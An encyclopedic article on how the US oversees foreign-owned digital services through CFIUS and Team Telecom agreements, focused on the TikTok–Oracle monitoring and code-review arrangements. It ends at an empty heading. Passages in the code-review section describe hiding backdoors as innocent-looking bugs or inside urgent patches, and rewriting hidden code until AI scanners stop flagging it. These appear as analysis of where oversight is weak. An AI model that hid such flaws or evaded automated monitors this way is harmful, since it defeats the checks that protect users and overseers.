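# Third-party monitoring of foreign-owned digital infrastructure under national security agreements

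## National security agreements and the outside monitor

Third-party monitoring under a national security agreement lets a government oversee a foreign-owned company that runs a digital service or communications network on its territory. The company signs a binding agreement that limits who may access its data, code and equipment. It often also hires a government-approved outside firm to check that it complies.

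A government that seeks a national security agreement wants to know what an app does with its citizens' messages, or whether anyone is copying the traffic at a cable station, but it neither owns nor operates the system, and the owner answers to another state. In *The Global Submarine Cable Network, Cybersecurity and Resilience*, written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Sherman (2024) warned that governments can compel companies by law, or coerce them outside it, to help with surveillance. Even an honest company may therefore not be free to keep its promises. The government could ban the service, but users would then lose it and the country would lose the foreign investment.

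American officials use the term mitigation when they allow a deal or grant a licence on conditions meant to reduce the security risk. The documents that set out these conditions have several names, including national security agreement, network security agreement and letter of agreement. "Security agreement" here covers them all. Two bodies in Washington negotiate them.

### CFIUS

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, or CFIUS, is a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign investments for national security risk. The Treasury chairs it. The other voting members are the departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the US Trade Representative and the White House science office.

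When President Ford created the committee by executive order in 1975, it could do little except observe. In 1988, Congress gave the President the power to block foreign acquisitions by adding section 721 to the Defense Production Act of 1950. Treasury officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that CFIUS at first signed mitigation agreements under the government's general power to make contracts (*Foreign Investment in the U.S.*, 2024). A 2007 statute gave it express authority to do so. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 extended the committee's reach to some non-controlling investments, including stakes in businesses that hold sensitive personal data on US citizens. It also required CFIUS to write a plan for monitoring compliance with each agreement.

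Filing a deal with CFIUS is usually voluntary but sometimes mandatory, and the committee can review a deal that nobody filed, even after it has closed. Companies have good reason to file because clearance brings a "safe harbor", meaning that neither CFIUS nor the President will reopen the deal except in specific circumstances, such as a material misstatement or a material breach of a security agreement. The review takes up to 45 days, and an investigation can add another 45. If the committee then refers the case to the President, the President must decide within 15 days.

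A completed case ends in clearance, clearance with mitigation, or prohibition. Only the President can prohibit a deal, or order the foreign owner to sell if the deal has already closed. The President must first find that there is credible evidence the foreign buyer might act against national security, and that other laws don't give adequate power to deal with the threat. Courts may not review these findings. Many troubled deals never reach the President because the parties withdraw.

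Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026), a law firm's digest of the committee's latest annual report, lists 207 full notices for 2025. CFIUS cleared 15 of them after signing mitigation agreements, and the President prohibited two deals. In seven other cases the parties abandoned the deal, either because the committee could find no measures that would resolve the risk or because they would not accept the measures it proposed. Only a minority of notices end in mitigation in any one year, but the agreements generally have no end date, so they accumulate. GAO counted about five in force in 2000 and almost 230 in 2022, and the committee was monitoring 234 in 2025. Many have nothing to do with software. Almost half of those that the Defense Department was monitoring at the end of 2022 dealt with assurance of supply.

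Under section 721, as codified, CFIUS may sign an agreement only if it determines that the terms resolve the national security concern. It must consider whether they are reasonably calculated to be effective, to make compliance verifiable, and to allow effective monitoring and enforcement. An unverifiable promise therefore counts against an agreement, even if the company makes it sincerely.

The terms can affect much of a digital business's daily operations. Measures that CFIUS adopted in 2025 included separating computer networks, keeping certain facilities and equipment in the United States, and giving the government notice and a chance to object before moving data to a new storage location. Some measures restricted communication between the American business and its foreign investor. The public rarely learns which company accepted which terms because the law makes filings confidential,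 including even the fact that a company has filed.

### Team Telecom

Telecommunications has a separate review because companies need a licence to provide it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, authorises international telecommunications services and the landing of submarine cables. It must also consent before foreign ownership of broadcasters and wireless carriers can exceed statutory limits. When an applicant has reportable foreign ownership, the FCC asks the security agencies for their view.

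For decades the agencies gave that view informally. The FCC (2020) identified the group known as "Team Telecom" as the departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Defense. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 13913* (2020) made the group a standing committee under the Attorney General. Its official name is the Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation in the United States Telecommunications Services Sector, but it is still called Team Telecom.

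The committee has 120 days for an initial review, starting when its chair judges the applicant's answers complete. If its standard conditions can't deal with the risk, it has 90 more days for a second assessment. Meanwhile, the Director of National Intelligence writes an analysis of the threat. The committee can then tell the FCC that it has no objection, recommend a licence with conditions, or recommend refusal.

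The FCC makes the decision. An executive order can organise the advice that agencies give, but the legal power over the company comes from the FCC's licensing authority. The FCC makes compliance with the agreed measures a condition of the licence, and Team Telecom monitors that compliance. If the company breaches the measures and doesn't correct the breach, Team Telecom can recommend that the FCC change or revoke the licence.

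Team Telecom can also, by majority vote, review a licence that the FCC granted years ago for new risks. A company with a CFIUS clearance has more protection against being reviewed again. But a later president could rewrite or withdraw the order that established Team Telecom, and in December 2024 Sherman urged Congress to establish it in statute, with matching powers and funding. He said its advice had informed the FCC's decision in 2021 to effectively expel China Telecom, a Chinese state-owned carrier.

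Some deals go through both reviews. According to the Department of Justice's *The Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation*, the FCC's review concerns the licence to operate, CFIUS examines every element of the transaction, and the two proceed independently. All three Team Telecom departments also sit on CFIUS, so the same agencies may deal with the same company in both.

### The four parties to a monitored agreement

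After a national security agreement is signed, someone has to check whether the company is complying with it. CFIUS practice is the better documented, and it involves four parties when the agreement provides for an outside monitor.

The company, meaning the business in the United States, typically appoints an internal security officer to oversee compliance, writes the detailed policies that the agreement requires, and reports its own actual and suspected violations. GAO found one agreement that gave the company 14 days to nominate its security officer, who had to be a US citizen living in the country, hold no other nationality, and be eligible for a Secret-level clearance.

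The foreign parent mostly gives up access and control. It may lose access to protected data, and rules may govern what it and its subsidiary can disclose to each other. Some agreements go further and transfer the parent's governance rights to a proxy holder or voting trustee, leaving it with a financial stake but no say in the business.

The monitoring agency is the government department that checks whether the company keeps the agreement. Since 2019 the Treasury has appointed itself and at least one other department to monitor each new CFIUS agreement. The agency interviews and approves candidates for the security posts, approves the company's policies, and can usually inspect premises, records and systems. Officials told GAO that they often bring specialists on site visits, such as Navy engineers, Army chemists and Energy Department physicists.

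A third-party monitor is a private firm that checks compliance and reports to the government. The company hires and pays the monitor, but the agency can approve or reject the firm and comment on its work plan. To protect the monitor's independence, the statute requires CFIUS to ensure that the monitor owes the company no fiduciary duty (a legal duty to put a client's interests first). The monitor works alongside the company continuously. The agreement may also, or instead, require a third-party auditor to judge whether the company complied over a defined past period. In one agreement that GAO examined, the company had to replace certain software, and a monitor had to review the replacement on site and report periodically to the agencies.

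Suppose an agreement requires customer records to stay in American data centres. The company would pay the monitor and give it access to its buildings and to the logs that show where data goes. The monitor would check the logs against the requirement and report its findings to the agency. If something looked wrong, the agency could ask the company to explain, order changes or send its own people. The foreign parent would have agreed to stay out of much of this process, but it would depend on the company, the monitor and the agency to get the terms right because its investment would be at stake.

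Of 19 agreements that GAO reviewed, eight required the company to hire an outside monitor, while 16 gave the government itself a right of access and inspection. GAO cautioned that the 19 don't represent agreements in general, but within that sample, outside monitors seem to supplement the government's own monitoring more than replace it. CFIUS similarly describes them as extra technical or industry expertise that it can deploy quickly where needed.

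### TikTok, ByteDance and Oracle

A proposed agreement on TikTok would have relied much more heavily on outside firms. TikTok is a short-video app with more than 200 million users in the United States, and its parent company, ByteDance, is headquartered in Beijing. US officials mainly feared that the Chinese government could obtain users' data and manipulate what they see. Much of the plan to address these fears depended on Oracle, an American software and cloud-computing company.

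Oracle appears in three separate arrangements, which are easy to run together:

- Project Texas is TikTok's voluntary programme, which it made public in January 2023, to separate US data and operations from ByteDance, with Oracle as host and reviewer.
- The draft agreement of August 2022 is the security agreement that TikTok and ByteDance proposed to CFIUS, and that the government did not sign, under which Oracle would have become the "trusted technology provider", hosting the service, inspecting its code, controlling its data and reporting to the government.
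- The joint venture of January 2026 is a majority American-owned company that now secures TikTok's US data, app and algorithm, with Oracle as its "trusted security partner".

In a court petition against the law that required ByteDance to sell the app or see it banned, TikTok (2024) said it had voluntarily spent more than $2 billion on Project Texas and that the draft agreement was 90 pages long. The lawsuit also made the draft public, which is why much more is known about this plan than about most CFIUS agreements.

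Without a signed agreement, some of the oversight planned for Project Texas could not begin. Perault (2024), in *Has TikTok Implemented Project Texas?*, reported that Oracle was already hosting the US service, watching data flows and reviewing source code. But two of the six planned monitors, the third-party monitor and the annual auditor, did not exist because there was no agreement for them to check. TikTok's US unit also could not set up a process for reporting risks to the government, which had not agreed to receive such reports. Perault relied entirely on a briefing from TikTok, which was by then suing the government and had given money to the university centre he directed. His account of what was working therefore deserves some caution. It is harder to doubt that Project Texas had an outside reviewer but no government agency monitoring it.

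The joint venture changed who owns the business. SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026) reported its completion on 22 January. According to Silver Lake's announcement, *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, Oracle holds 15% and has one executive on the seven-member board, while ByteDance keeps 19.9%. Fortune (2026) identified ownership as the key difference from the earlier proposal, though the government's reasons for refusing one plan and accepting the other need a fuller account. In late May 2026, Senator Edward Markey was still writing to Oracle to ask for details of the new safeguards (Markey, 2026).

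Designers of international agreements on AI face the same problem of access. If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of the most powerful AI systems, each would want evidence from inside the other's data centres. Neither would be keen to admit the other's inspectors, who might copy a valuable model or learn how to attack the facility. But each might admit an intermediary, perhaps a company or a technical institute, if both governments trusted it enough to give it access. The intermediary could examine the machines and report only whether the terms were being kept. Oracle was supposed to play a somewhat similar role between ByteDance and Washington, for a service that was already running and with its duties spelled out in a draft contract.

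## Who appoints, pays and directs the monitor

The draft agreement of August 2022 sets out in unusual detail how a third-party monitor would be appointed, do its work and be removed. Because the agreement never took effect, it is better evidence of the terms on offer than of what works. Ama Adams, a partner at Ropes & Gray, told Forbes that the government's right to inspect facilities and the use of a third-party monitor were somewhat typical, but that she had never seen language go so far in setting up a structure with "allegiance to the United States" (Ropes & Gray, 2023).

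A new company, TikTok U.S. Data Security, was at the centre of that structure and would have run the parts of the service that handle American users' data. TikTok's American company would have owned it and ByteDance would have funded it, but neither could have directed its operations except where the agreement allowed. TikTok U.S. Data Security is separate from the joint venture of January 2026.

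### From nomination to replacement

CFIUS must first decide whether it wants a monitor. Under the U.S. Code, its compliance plan for each agreement must state whether an independent entity will carry out reviews, how often they will happen, and what will happen if the company doesn't cooperate. *Third Party Monitors in CFIUS National Security Mitigation Agreements* (Cook, Levesque and Shahid, 2021) argues that a monitor helps most when the foreign buyer looks risky, the business holds a lot of sensitive data, or the company is too sprawling or inexperienced to run a compliance programme alone. Cook, Levesque and Shahid all worked for Ankura, a firm that provides monitoring, so they know the job well but have an interest in recommending it.

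Under the TikTok draft, the companies had 30 days from signing to nominate a monitor. The monitor had to be an American firm, and normally only US citizens living in the United States could do the work. The firm could not have any past or present contractual, financial or fiduciary relationship with ByteDance, TikTok or their affiliates.

The monitoring agencies then had 30 days to object, counting from the day they judged the information complete. If they did not object, the nomination stood. If they did, the companies had five days to offer another name, and after a second objection they had to offer three candidates for the agencies to choose from. The government could therefore refuse anyone, but it always chose from names the companies had supplied. An overstretched agency could also let a weak candidate through by missing the deadline.

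The US subsidiary then negotiated a contract with the monitor, and the agencies had another 30 days to object to its terms. If everyone used the full time allowed and nobody objected, the monitor would have had a contract 103 days after the agreement was signed. The contract had to make the agencies third-party beneficiaries, a status that generally lets someone outside a contract enforce it.

The US subsidiary paid all the monitor's fees and expenses, as well as the cost of any exercise in which the monitor had testers attack the company's systems to look for weaknesses. The companies could not withhold payment in retaliation for what the monitor reported. Cook and colleagues say monitoring has the advantage of moving much of the cost from the agencies to the companies, because the agencies can then oversee more agreements. Congress was also concerned about capacity, and told CFIUS to check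 compliance in ways that don't needlessly take resources from reviewing new deals.

The monitor's access was widest inside the US subsidiary, where it could go anywhere its work required. It could attend every board and committee meeting without a vote, and it normally received the papers at least a day in advance. It could also enter the premises of TikTok's American company, but perhaps only with an escort. All the companies, including ByteDance, had to give the monitor any information it considered necessary. The agencies had their own general right to inspect premises and servers in the United States, on one day's notice or, in an emergency, none. The monitor would probably have depended on what ByteDance chose to show it about events inside the company's offices in China.

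The monitor reported directly to the agencies and had to follow their guidance. It had to tell them about any actual or potential violation within one day. Once a year it also sent them a confidential summary of its work, including any restrictions it had faced, and neither the companies nor Oracle could ask for a copy. The monitor could therefore report trouble getting into a building or obtaining a log without its client seeing the report.

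The US subsidiary could not dismiss the monitor without the agencies' written consent. The agencies could have it dismissed at any time and for any reason, and the subsidiary had three days to comply. The companies would then nominate a successor through the same process.

Once the monitor was in place, the agencies held most of the power over it. The company's influence came mainly from choosing the candidates and paying the monitor. This influence may matter more for a monitor's next job than for its current one, because other companies facing CFIUS review will draw up their own lists of candidates. They might list firms known to be strict less often, though the agencies might also veto more of the firms known to be lenient. Which pressure is stronger depends on how readily the agencies reject candidates.

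The monitor works more closely with the company day to day than its reporting line suggests. According to Cook and colleagues, a good monitor coaches the company, supplies template policies, and agrees with the security officer which controls it will review in each period. It may even argue to the agencies for the company's preferred outcome. This probably helps an honest company comply, and it gives the agencies someone who understands the business. But a monitor that helped design a safeguard has a reason to conclude that it works, and a company that knows which controls are due for review can prepare for the review.

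Cook and colleagues want each agreement to specify the monitor's duties and qualifications, and they cite the Justice Department's 2018 policy on monitors in criminal settlements as a useful benchmark. Clearer duties would reduce arguments over scope, but the company would still choose the candidates and pay the one selected.

### What the no-fiduciary-duty rule prevents

Federal law has one rule that directly addresses a monitor's conflicts of interest, 50 U.S.C. 4565(l)(6)(E). When the parties to a CFIUS agreement hire an independent entity from outside the government to monitor compliance, CFIUS must prevent a conflict of interest by ensuring that the entity "owes no fiduciary duty to the parties".

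The rule stops a company from appointing a monitor who already owes it loyalty, such as its own lawyer. It also means that a monitor that finds a breach can't excuse itself by claiming a duty to protect the client paying its fees.

But the rule covers only one source of conflict and omits fees, shareholdings, other business between the two firms, and the hope of future work. A consultant on an ordinary commercial contract often owes the client no fiduciary duty, so it could satisfy the statute when hired and still have a financial reason to write lenient reports, because it wants to keep the client.

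The rule also doesn't cover the company's own security officers and directors, who aren't independent entities. Instead, CFIUS has published its expectations that they will act in what they reasonably believe is the national security interest, be available to meet the agencies without colleagues present, and promptly disclose any conflict with other posts they hold in the company.

The rule also does not require the monitor to be loyal to the government. The TikTok draft added that requirement by giving the monitor a fiduciary duty to the monitoring agencies. Cook and colleagues describe such a duty as usual. In this setting, an "independent" monitor is independent of the company but works for the government.

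### Six overseers in the TikTok draft

The third-party monitor was one of six bodies that would have overseen TikTok's American service. Several had overlapping jobs, and one, Oracle, also ran the servers.

| Role | Main task | Who chose it | Whom it answered to | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted technology provider (Oracle) | Host the service, inspect its code and control access to its data | The draft named Oracle; the agencies could order a replacement | ByteDance and the US subsidiary under contract; it reported breaches to the monitor and the agencies | ByteDance and the TikTok companies, at industry rates |
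| Source code inspector | Examine the code separately from Oracle | The US subsidiary and Oracle, unless the agencies objected | The agencies and the monitor, with copies to the companies and Oracle | The companies, through money set aside each year in escrow |
| Third-party monitor | Watch compliance continuously | The companies, unless the agencies objected | The agencies | The US subsidiary |
| Third-party auditor | Judge overall compliance when the agencies asked, at most once a year | The company under audit, unless the agencies objected | The agencies, with copies to the monitor and the security committee | The company under audit |
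| Cybersecurity auditor | Test the security work of the US subsidiary and Oracle | The US subsidiary, unless the agencies objected | The agencies, which received its preliminary and final findings | The US subsidiary |
| Security committee | Decide all security matters inside the US subsidiary | The companies, unless the agencies objected | The agencies and the US subsidiary, with national security first | The US subsidiary |

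Almost all of this money came from ByteDance, directly or through the US subsidiary that it had to fund. The draft included some protection against deliberate underfunding. The subsidiary had to tell the monitor and the agencies if it thought it had too little money to meet its obligations, and Oracle had to warn the agencies if its own funding fell short. The source code inspector had firmer protection because the companies had to put money into the escrow account in advance. The terms for the third-party monitor included no such account.

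TikTok's American company, TikTok Inc., also kept some influence over Oracle's pay. The board of its US subsidiary needed its consent to agree or change material terms with Oracle on fees or service levels, so the group being inspected could veto what its inspector was paid. Using that veto to underfund Oracle would have delayed TikTok's own releases, because app updates could not reach American users until Oracle had finished inspecting them. The agencies could also order changes to Oracle's contract to secure compliance.

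The "allegiance" that surprised Adams was most explicit in the security committee. Its members would have been the subsidiary's three directors, who had to be American citizens with no other nationality, unless the agencies made an exception, and to have no past or present ties to ByteDance. Company directors normally serve the company, but these would have owed duties only to the agencies and the subsidiary. If those duties conflicted, they would have had to put the national security interest first, as the agencies defined it.

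Each director negotiated pay with TikTok Inc., and the package could include stock awards from any of the companies that signed the agreement, which would have included ByteDance. But the same clause barred directors from any financial relationship with ByteDance, so the agencies would presumably have had to decide whether a director could hold ByteDance shares. Each director's pay was fixed for the whole term, which at least prevented TikTok from offering a rise in return for a favourable decision.

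The draft also let Oracle bypass its customer and take security concerns to the agencies. If Oracle and the US subsidiary disagreed about whether code was secure, the security committee's view prevailed, but Oracle could appeal to the agencies, whose decision was final. If Oracle believed it had found malicious code, it had to tell the agencies and the monitor before it told ByteDance, and it could remove details from the version ByteDance saw.

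The draft did less to ensure independence from Oracle. It barred the third-party monitor from having ties to ByteDance and TikTok, and the cybersecurity auditor from having ties to ByteDance and its affiliates, but neither rule covered ties to Oracle. A firm that earned most of its income from Oracle could have met the written independence rules for either job, though the agencies might still have rejected it. Oracle also helped choose the source code inspector and helped the subsidiary plan the cybersecurity audit, which covered Oracle's own work. The negotiators seem to have treated Oracle as one of the safeguards against ByteDance.

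### Oracle as host, reviewer and shareholder

There were good reasons to give Oracle so much of the job. A firm that runs the servers can keep its own records, see which programs are running and cut off suspicious connections, while a monitor that visits once a quarter sees the records that the company prepares for it. The draft relied on this access, requiring software for the US platform to be built inside Oracle's cloud and letting Oracle block unexpected traffic between ByteDance's systems and some of the servers that deliver videos. Few firms could host a service of TikTok's size and also supply engineers to inspect it. Splitting the work would have given a second outside firm deep access to the same systems.

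Oracle would have had a conflict of interest because it would have been inspecting a customer. A report of serious violations could lead the government to restrict or close the service, and Oracle would then lose the hosting revenue. Oracle would also have been checking work it had taken part in. If data leaked because Oracle had set up a storage system badly, or if harmful code got past its engineers, an honest report would have had to include Oracle's own failure. Under the draft, the third-party monitor would have watched Oracle's activities, the cybersecurity auditor would have tested them, and the agencies could have inspected its facilities and records on a day's notice. These checks could have worked reasonably well, provided that the people carrying them out were independent of Oracle too.

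The draft required ByteDance, TikTok and the US subsidiary to treat Oracle as an ordinary supplier at arm's length. After signing, they could not make any deal that gave Oracle shares in them or rights in their governance. They also could not own any part of Oracle.

Oracle now owns 15% of the joint venture and has a seat on its board. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, describes it as one of three managing investors. The draft's ban doesn't apply to the venture, which is a different company with different owners. But the companies proposed that ban in 2022 as one of the measures to make Oracle a credible overseer, and the reasons for it still apply.

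Owning a stake gives Oracle another reason to prevent Chinese manipulation, because a scandal could destroy much of the value of its shares. But once something has gone wrong, disclosing it could destroy the same value, so ownership may also make Oracle less reliable in reporting problems. For a government that depends on Oracle's reports, this second effect is more worrying.

The no-fiduciary-duty rule may not apply here. An executive on the venture's board may well owe duties to the venture, but the rule covers only an entity hired to monitor a CFIUS agreement. Oracle's contract with the venture isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether Oracle was hired to do that.

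### Markey's questions to Oracle

The venture's announcement said that Oracle would "assist" in reviewing source code. In a letter to Oracle's two chief executives on 29 May 2026, Senator Markey asked whether Oracle's employees would review the code themselves, whether Oracle would audit or validate the venture's own review, and whether Oracle would have a continuing role. He also asked for a copy of the contract.

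Oracle's role depends a good deal on whether the verb is "review", "audit" or "assist". If Oracle reviews the code, its engineers read it and judge for themselves whether it is safe. If it audits, the venture's staff read the code and Oracle checks that they did so properly. Assisting could mean either of these, or little more than supplying the venture's staff with computers and tools. In the last case, Oracle's name would lend the review credibility without adding much independent judgement.

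Markey asked similar questions about the recommendation algorithm, which the venture has promised to retrain on American users' data. He asked whether Oracle would do the retraining or check that the venture had done it, and whether Oracle had authority over any other safeguard. In a companion letter, according to his office, he asked the venture for the terms of its licence from ByteDance.

Markey set a deadline of 18 June, and Oracle does not appear to have published a reply. He wrote that the company had already refused his staff's repeated requests for a briefing. That account comes from one side, since Markey criticizes the arrangement and opposed the 2024 law behind it. Shepardson, reporting on the letters in May, wrote that Oracle, the venture and the White House had not immediately responded to requests for comment, and that Congress had yet to hold a hearing on the deal. Oracle could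 answer most of Markey's questions by publishing the part of its contract that describes the code review.

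## Reviewing source code and the software built from it

Markey had to ask who now reviews TikTok's code. The draft agreement of August 2022 specifies who would have reviewed it under the earlier plan. The draft is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024), the court file from TikTok's challenge to the 2024 law.

Programmers write source code, which a trained person can read. A program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that a phone or server runs. A binary is very hard for people to read, so an inspector who has approved the source code still has to confirm that the binary came from that code and nothing else.

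### One update's route to the phone

Under the draft agreement, only ByteDance could alter TikTok's code, but Oracle would have had a live mirror copy and could have seen every change. ByteDance also had to supply a software bill of materials, which lists each component of a program and its origin. Oracle would have compared the components with this list, using digital signatures where it could, to catch anyone swapping a widely used component for a doctored one. These checks would have been weakest for software that other companies sell without its source code. Oracle had to verify such software only as far as it thought necessary and feasible, so a hidden function inside it could well have gone undetected.

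The update would then have entered a transparency centre, a secure site where outsiders can examine a company's code but can't take it away. The main centre had to be in the United States, though supporting ones could be in Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, and at least one had to be on Oracle's premises. To protect its trade secrets, ByteDance could require Oracle to inspect the code only in these centres. It could also run its own monitoring inside them, provided that this didn't compromise the confidentiality of Oracle's inspection. That condition was important because ByteDance could otherwise have learned which files the inspectors never opened.

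TikTok set up part of this without waiting for a signed agreement. According to its January 2024 fact sheet, *Protecting U.S. National Security Interests*, the first centre opened in Maryland in January 2023, and Oracle began reviewing all of the app's source code that July.

Inside the centre, Oracle's engineers would have searched for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) and malicious code. The draft defined malicious code to include anything that helps someone get round the agreement or spy on users. Oracle could choose its methods. Automated tools can scan a whole program for patterns that have caused trouble before, while people read the parts that seem most sensitive. In its fact sheet, TikTok promises "technology or human review", so an update might pass without anyone reading it.

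An engineer who wanted to hide something in source code would probably make it look like a mistake. A new upload function might leave out one permission check, so that a request worded in a certain way returned another user's private videos. Every line would look normal. A reviewer who noticed the gap could ask for a fix, but usually couldn't prove that it was deliberate. The engineer could also spread the change over several updates, each harmless by itself.

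If Oracle found a problem, it could demand a change but couldn't make the change itself. ByteDance had three days to respond with a plan. If it refused, and Oracle saw no other way to keep to the agreement, Oracle could give notice of two to four days and then suspend American users' access to all or part of the service. The agencies could waive the suspension, and so could a majority of the US subsidiary's security committee if it explained in detail to the agencies why the suspension wasn't needed.

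Once the code had passed review, Oracle and the US subsidiary would have compiled it without ByteDance's involvement. The server software had to be compiled inside Oracle's cloud. This arrangement would prevent a supplier from showing the inspector one program and shipping another. However, if someone had tampered with the compiler or another build tool, it could still insert instructions that appear nowhere in the source code. The draft partly addressed this risk by requiring ready-made software components to come from a store inside Oracle's cloud. Oracle would also have digitally signed a bill of materials showing which components went into the finished program, though a listed component could still be unsafe.

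Oracle would then have sent the app to the app stores, and the server software would have gone onto Oracle's cloud servers. The draft called for a chain of custody, a record of who handled the software at each stage, so that Oracle could show that nobody had replaced it along the way. But an app's behaviour also depends on the servers it connects to. A server can switch on a feature that has been in the app, unused, for months, so inspectors have to consider the app and the server software together.

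Under ByteDance's draft national security agreement, app updates had to wait for Oracle's inspection, but Oracle could inspect a server update up to 30 days after it went live. A harmful server change could therefore have run for a month, and ByteDance might have replaced it with a clean version before Oracle inspected it. Because the draft let Oracle see every change, Oracle could have found the old version later, but it couldn't have recovered any data that had already been sent elsewhere.

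An urgent security patch would have put the process under the most strain. The draft exempted time-sensitive app changes from waiting for a regular release date but not from inspection, and Oracle alone decided when an inspection was complete. Still, users would remain exposed during the inspection to a flaw that attackers might already know about, so Oracle's engineers would be under pressure to approve the patch quickly. Someone inside ByteDance could exploit this by planting a flaw, arranging for its discovery, and putting a second flaw that was harder to detect into the repair. There would be less pressure with a server patch, but only because it could go live before it was inspected.

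### Two billion lines of code

The Justice Department thought TikTok was too big for this kind of review. The second volume of the appendix filed with the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) contains a sworn declaration by David Newman, then a senior official in the department's National Security Division. ByteDance had told the government in 2022 that the platform contained 2 billion lines of source code. By comparison, Newman put Zoom at 10 million lines and Windows at about 50 million. Oracle had estimated that it would need three years to review TikTok's code, even if ByteDance stopped changing it.

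To finish in three years, Oracle would have had to review about 1.8 million lines a day, with no days off. That would have taken nearly 230 engineers, even if each read 1,000 lines an hour for eight hours a day, which is very fast for careful work. The code would also have kept changing. If ByteDance had rewritten just 0.1% of it each day, the reviewers would have had 2 million changed lines to read daily, more than they could finish, and would never have reached the old code.

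TikTok answered with declarations from Christopher Simkins, who had represented the Justice Department on CFIUS and founded a cybersecurity company; Steven Weber, a professor at Berkeley; and Will Farrell, the US subsidiary's security officer. All three were speaking for TikTok's side, but some of their points are good.

Simkins called the comparison with Zoom and Windows misleading, because the 2 billion lines covered the whole platform, including the software on its servers. TikTok's iPhone app had 18.6 million lines, less than 1% of the total, and would take about ten days to review at Oracle's estimated pace. The app is also the part that runs on people's phones, so it makes sense to inspect it first. But the software that chooses what Americans see runs on the servers, and the app's small size doesn't make that software easier to review.

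Simkins also argued that the size of the code matters less than how programmers have organised it. Much of a large program consists of open-source components, and a tool can find where TikTok's copies differ from the public originals. After one full review, inspectors need to check only the changes. They can also run the finished program in a sealed environment and watch what it does. Simkins wrote that he had set up reviews for the government of systems at least as large, including telecommunications equipment.

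Farrell said that TikTok had explained to the Justice Department how Oracle could review the code in order of risk, starting with the app and leaving third-party open-source code until later. Oracle would still have had access to all the code and could have run automated tools on all of it. TikTok also suggested adding outside specialists in app testing, and by June 2024 it had hired HaystackID, OnDefend and Mandiant.

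Newman's declaration said that "perfect review would be an impossibility". Weber objected to that standard because no company reviews its software perfectly, and security specialists aim instead to make an attack more trouble than it is worth. He added that China could buy Americans' data on the open market or steal it from somewhere less well guarded. His reasoning is sensible for most attackers but less reassuring here, because a government with power over the people who write the code might need so little effort to add a flaw that it would try even with only a moderate chance of the flaw surviving review.

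The draft required Oracle to complete the first review within 180 days of the date set for the new system to begin operating, unless the agencies gave it longer. Oracle would have had to review about 11 million lines a day, six times the pace in its own estimate. It could meet this deadline only if tools scanned most of the code and people read a small part of it. This is normal practice in the industry, as Simkins said, and it would probably catch most known kinds of flaw, but it would be much weaker against a new kind that somebody had carefully hidden. If Oracle then reviewed only changes to the code, anything the first review had missed would remain.

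Oracle's three-year estimate probably dates from 2022 or earlier. AI models have since become far better at reading code, so the estimate is no longer a good guide to how long the review would take. A model can read every line, including the many that engineers would not have had time for, and compare each update with what the programmer claimed it was for.

The work then shifts to checking what the models flag. If a model flagged one item for every 10,000 lines, there would be 200,000 items to check across the whole platform. At an hour each, this would take 100 engineers about a year. AI can do much of the checking too, but the government would then be relying on a model to identify which items are harmless.

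ByteDance's engineers could also run commercially available AI models over their own code before submitting it, and rewrite a hidden function until no model flagged it. Oracle might respond by using models that ByteDance couldn't obtain. It could also plant flaws in a test copy of the code and measure how many the models found. That would give the government an estimate of how often the review misses flaws, which would be more useful than a count of the lines reviewed.

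### Heating and the recommendation model

Newman's stronger argument was that even a complete review wouldn't show how people use the software. His example was "heating", TikTok's name for staff boosting a chosen video so that more people see it. Staff can have ordinary business reasons to do this, such as promoting a concert or helping a new creator find an audience. Viewers can't tell when staff have boosted a video.

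An inspector could read all of the heating code, which shows a selected video to more people, and find nothing wrong with it. The code does the same thing whether an employee has picked a football clip or a political video that Chinese officials want Americans to see. Any harm would come from the choice of video, and the source code contains no record of that choice.

Simkins replied that inspectors could audit the choices. Every heating campaign had an identification number, and the US subsidiary would have had to approve each campaign before Americans saw the videos. Oracle and the third-party monitor could then have compared the records with TikTok's published policies. This is a much better check than reading the code, and it would make crude propaganda risky. It would work less well for a video that fits the policy, because an employee might boost a clip about a foreign war for its newsworthiness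 or because someone in Beijing asked for it, and the records could look the same.

The recommendation engine raises a related difficulty because there may be no individual decision to audit. According to the federal appeals court that heard TikTok's case, the engine gathers a pool of videos that a user might like, then scores and ranks them with machine-learning models. Programmers write the code that trains such a model, but they don't set by hand the very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its scores. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model gets better at predicting what people will watch.

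An inspector can read a recommendation model's training code and still not know what the model has learned. The model could rank videos about Taiwan lower even if no line of code mentions Taiwan. This tendency would be spread across the weights, and it might have come from the training data, the goal the engineers set, or users' preferences. To find it, inspectors would have to test the model's behaviour, for example by creating accounts that differ in one respect and comparing the videos they receive.

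Under the draft, Oracle would have done this kind of testing periodically to check that the engine behaved as its documentation described. If it didn't, the security committee and the third-party monitor could have made an "adverse finding", and ByteDance would have had to fix the problem. But an adverse finding could not have rested solely on evidence about outcomes because, according to the draft, a machine-learning system can produce varied results while working exactly as described.

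Researchers at Rutgers University found that hashtags about Tiananmen Square were far more common on Instagram than on TikTok, by 8,000% according to Senator Maria Cantwell, who cited the comparison in the Senate in April 2024. A gap that large deserves an investigation, but the two services differ in age and in who uses them, so the figure alone can't show that anyone manipulated the recommendation engine. The drafters therefore had a reason to require more evidence than outcomes. But outcomes may be the only evidence an inspector can get about a trained model, and a rule that they are never enough could protect a model even if someone had manipulated it.

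Simkins argued that the review had the narrower purpose of stopping outsiders from interfering with the engine after it went into service. The US subsidiary would have trained the engine inside Oracle's cloud, on data that ByteDance couldn't access. Farrell said the subsidiary was already doing this in 2024, whereas Newman said TikTok would not agree to stop sending Americans' data to Beijing to train the algorithm. If Farrell was right, ByteDance had lost one way of influencing the model, but it still wrote the code that specified what the model should learn to predict.

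### Britain's Huawei centre

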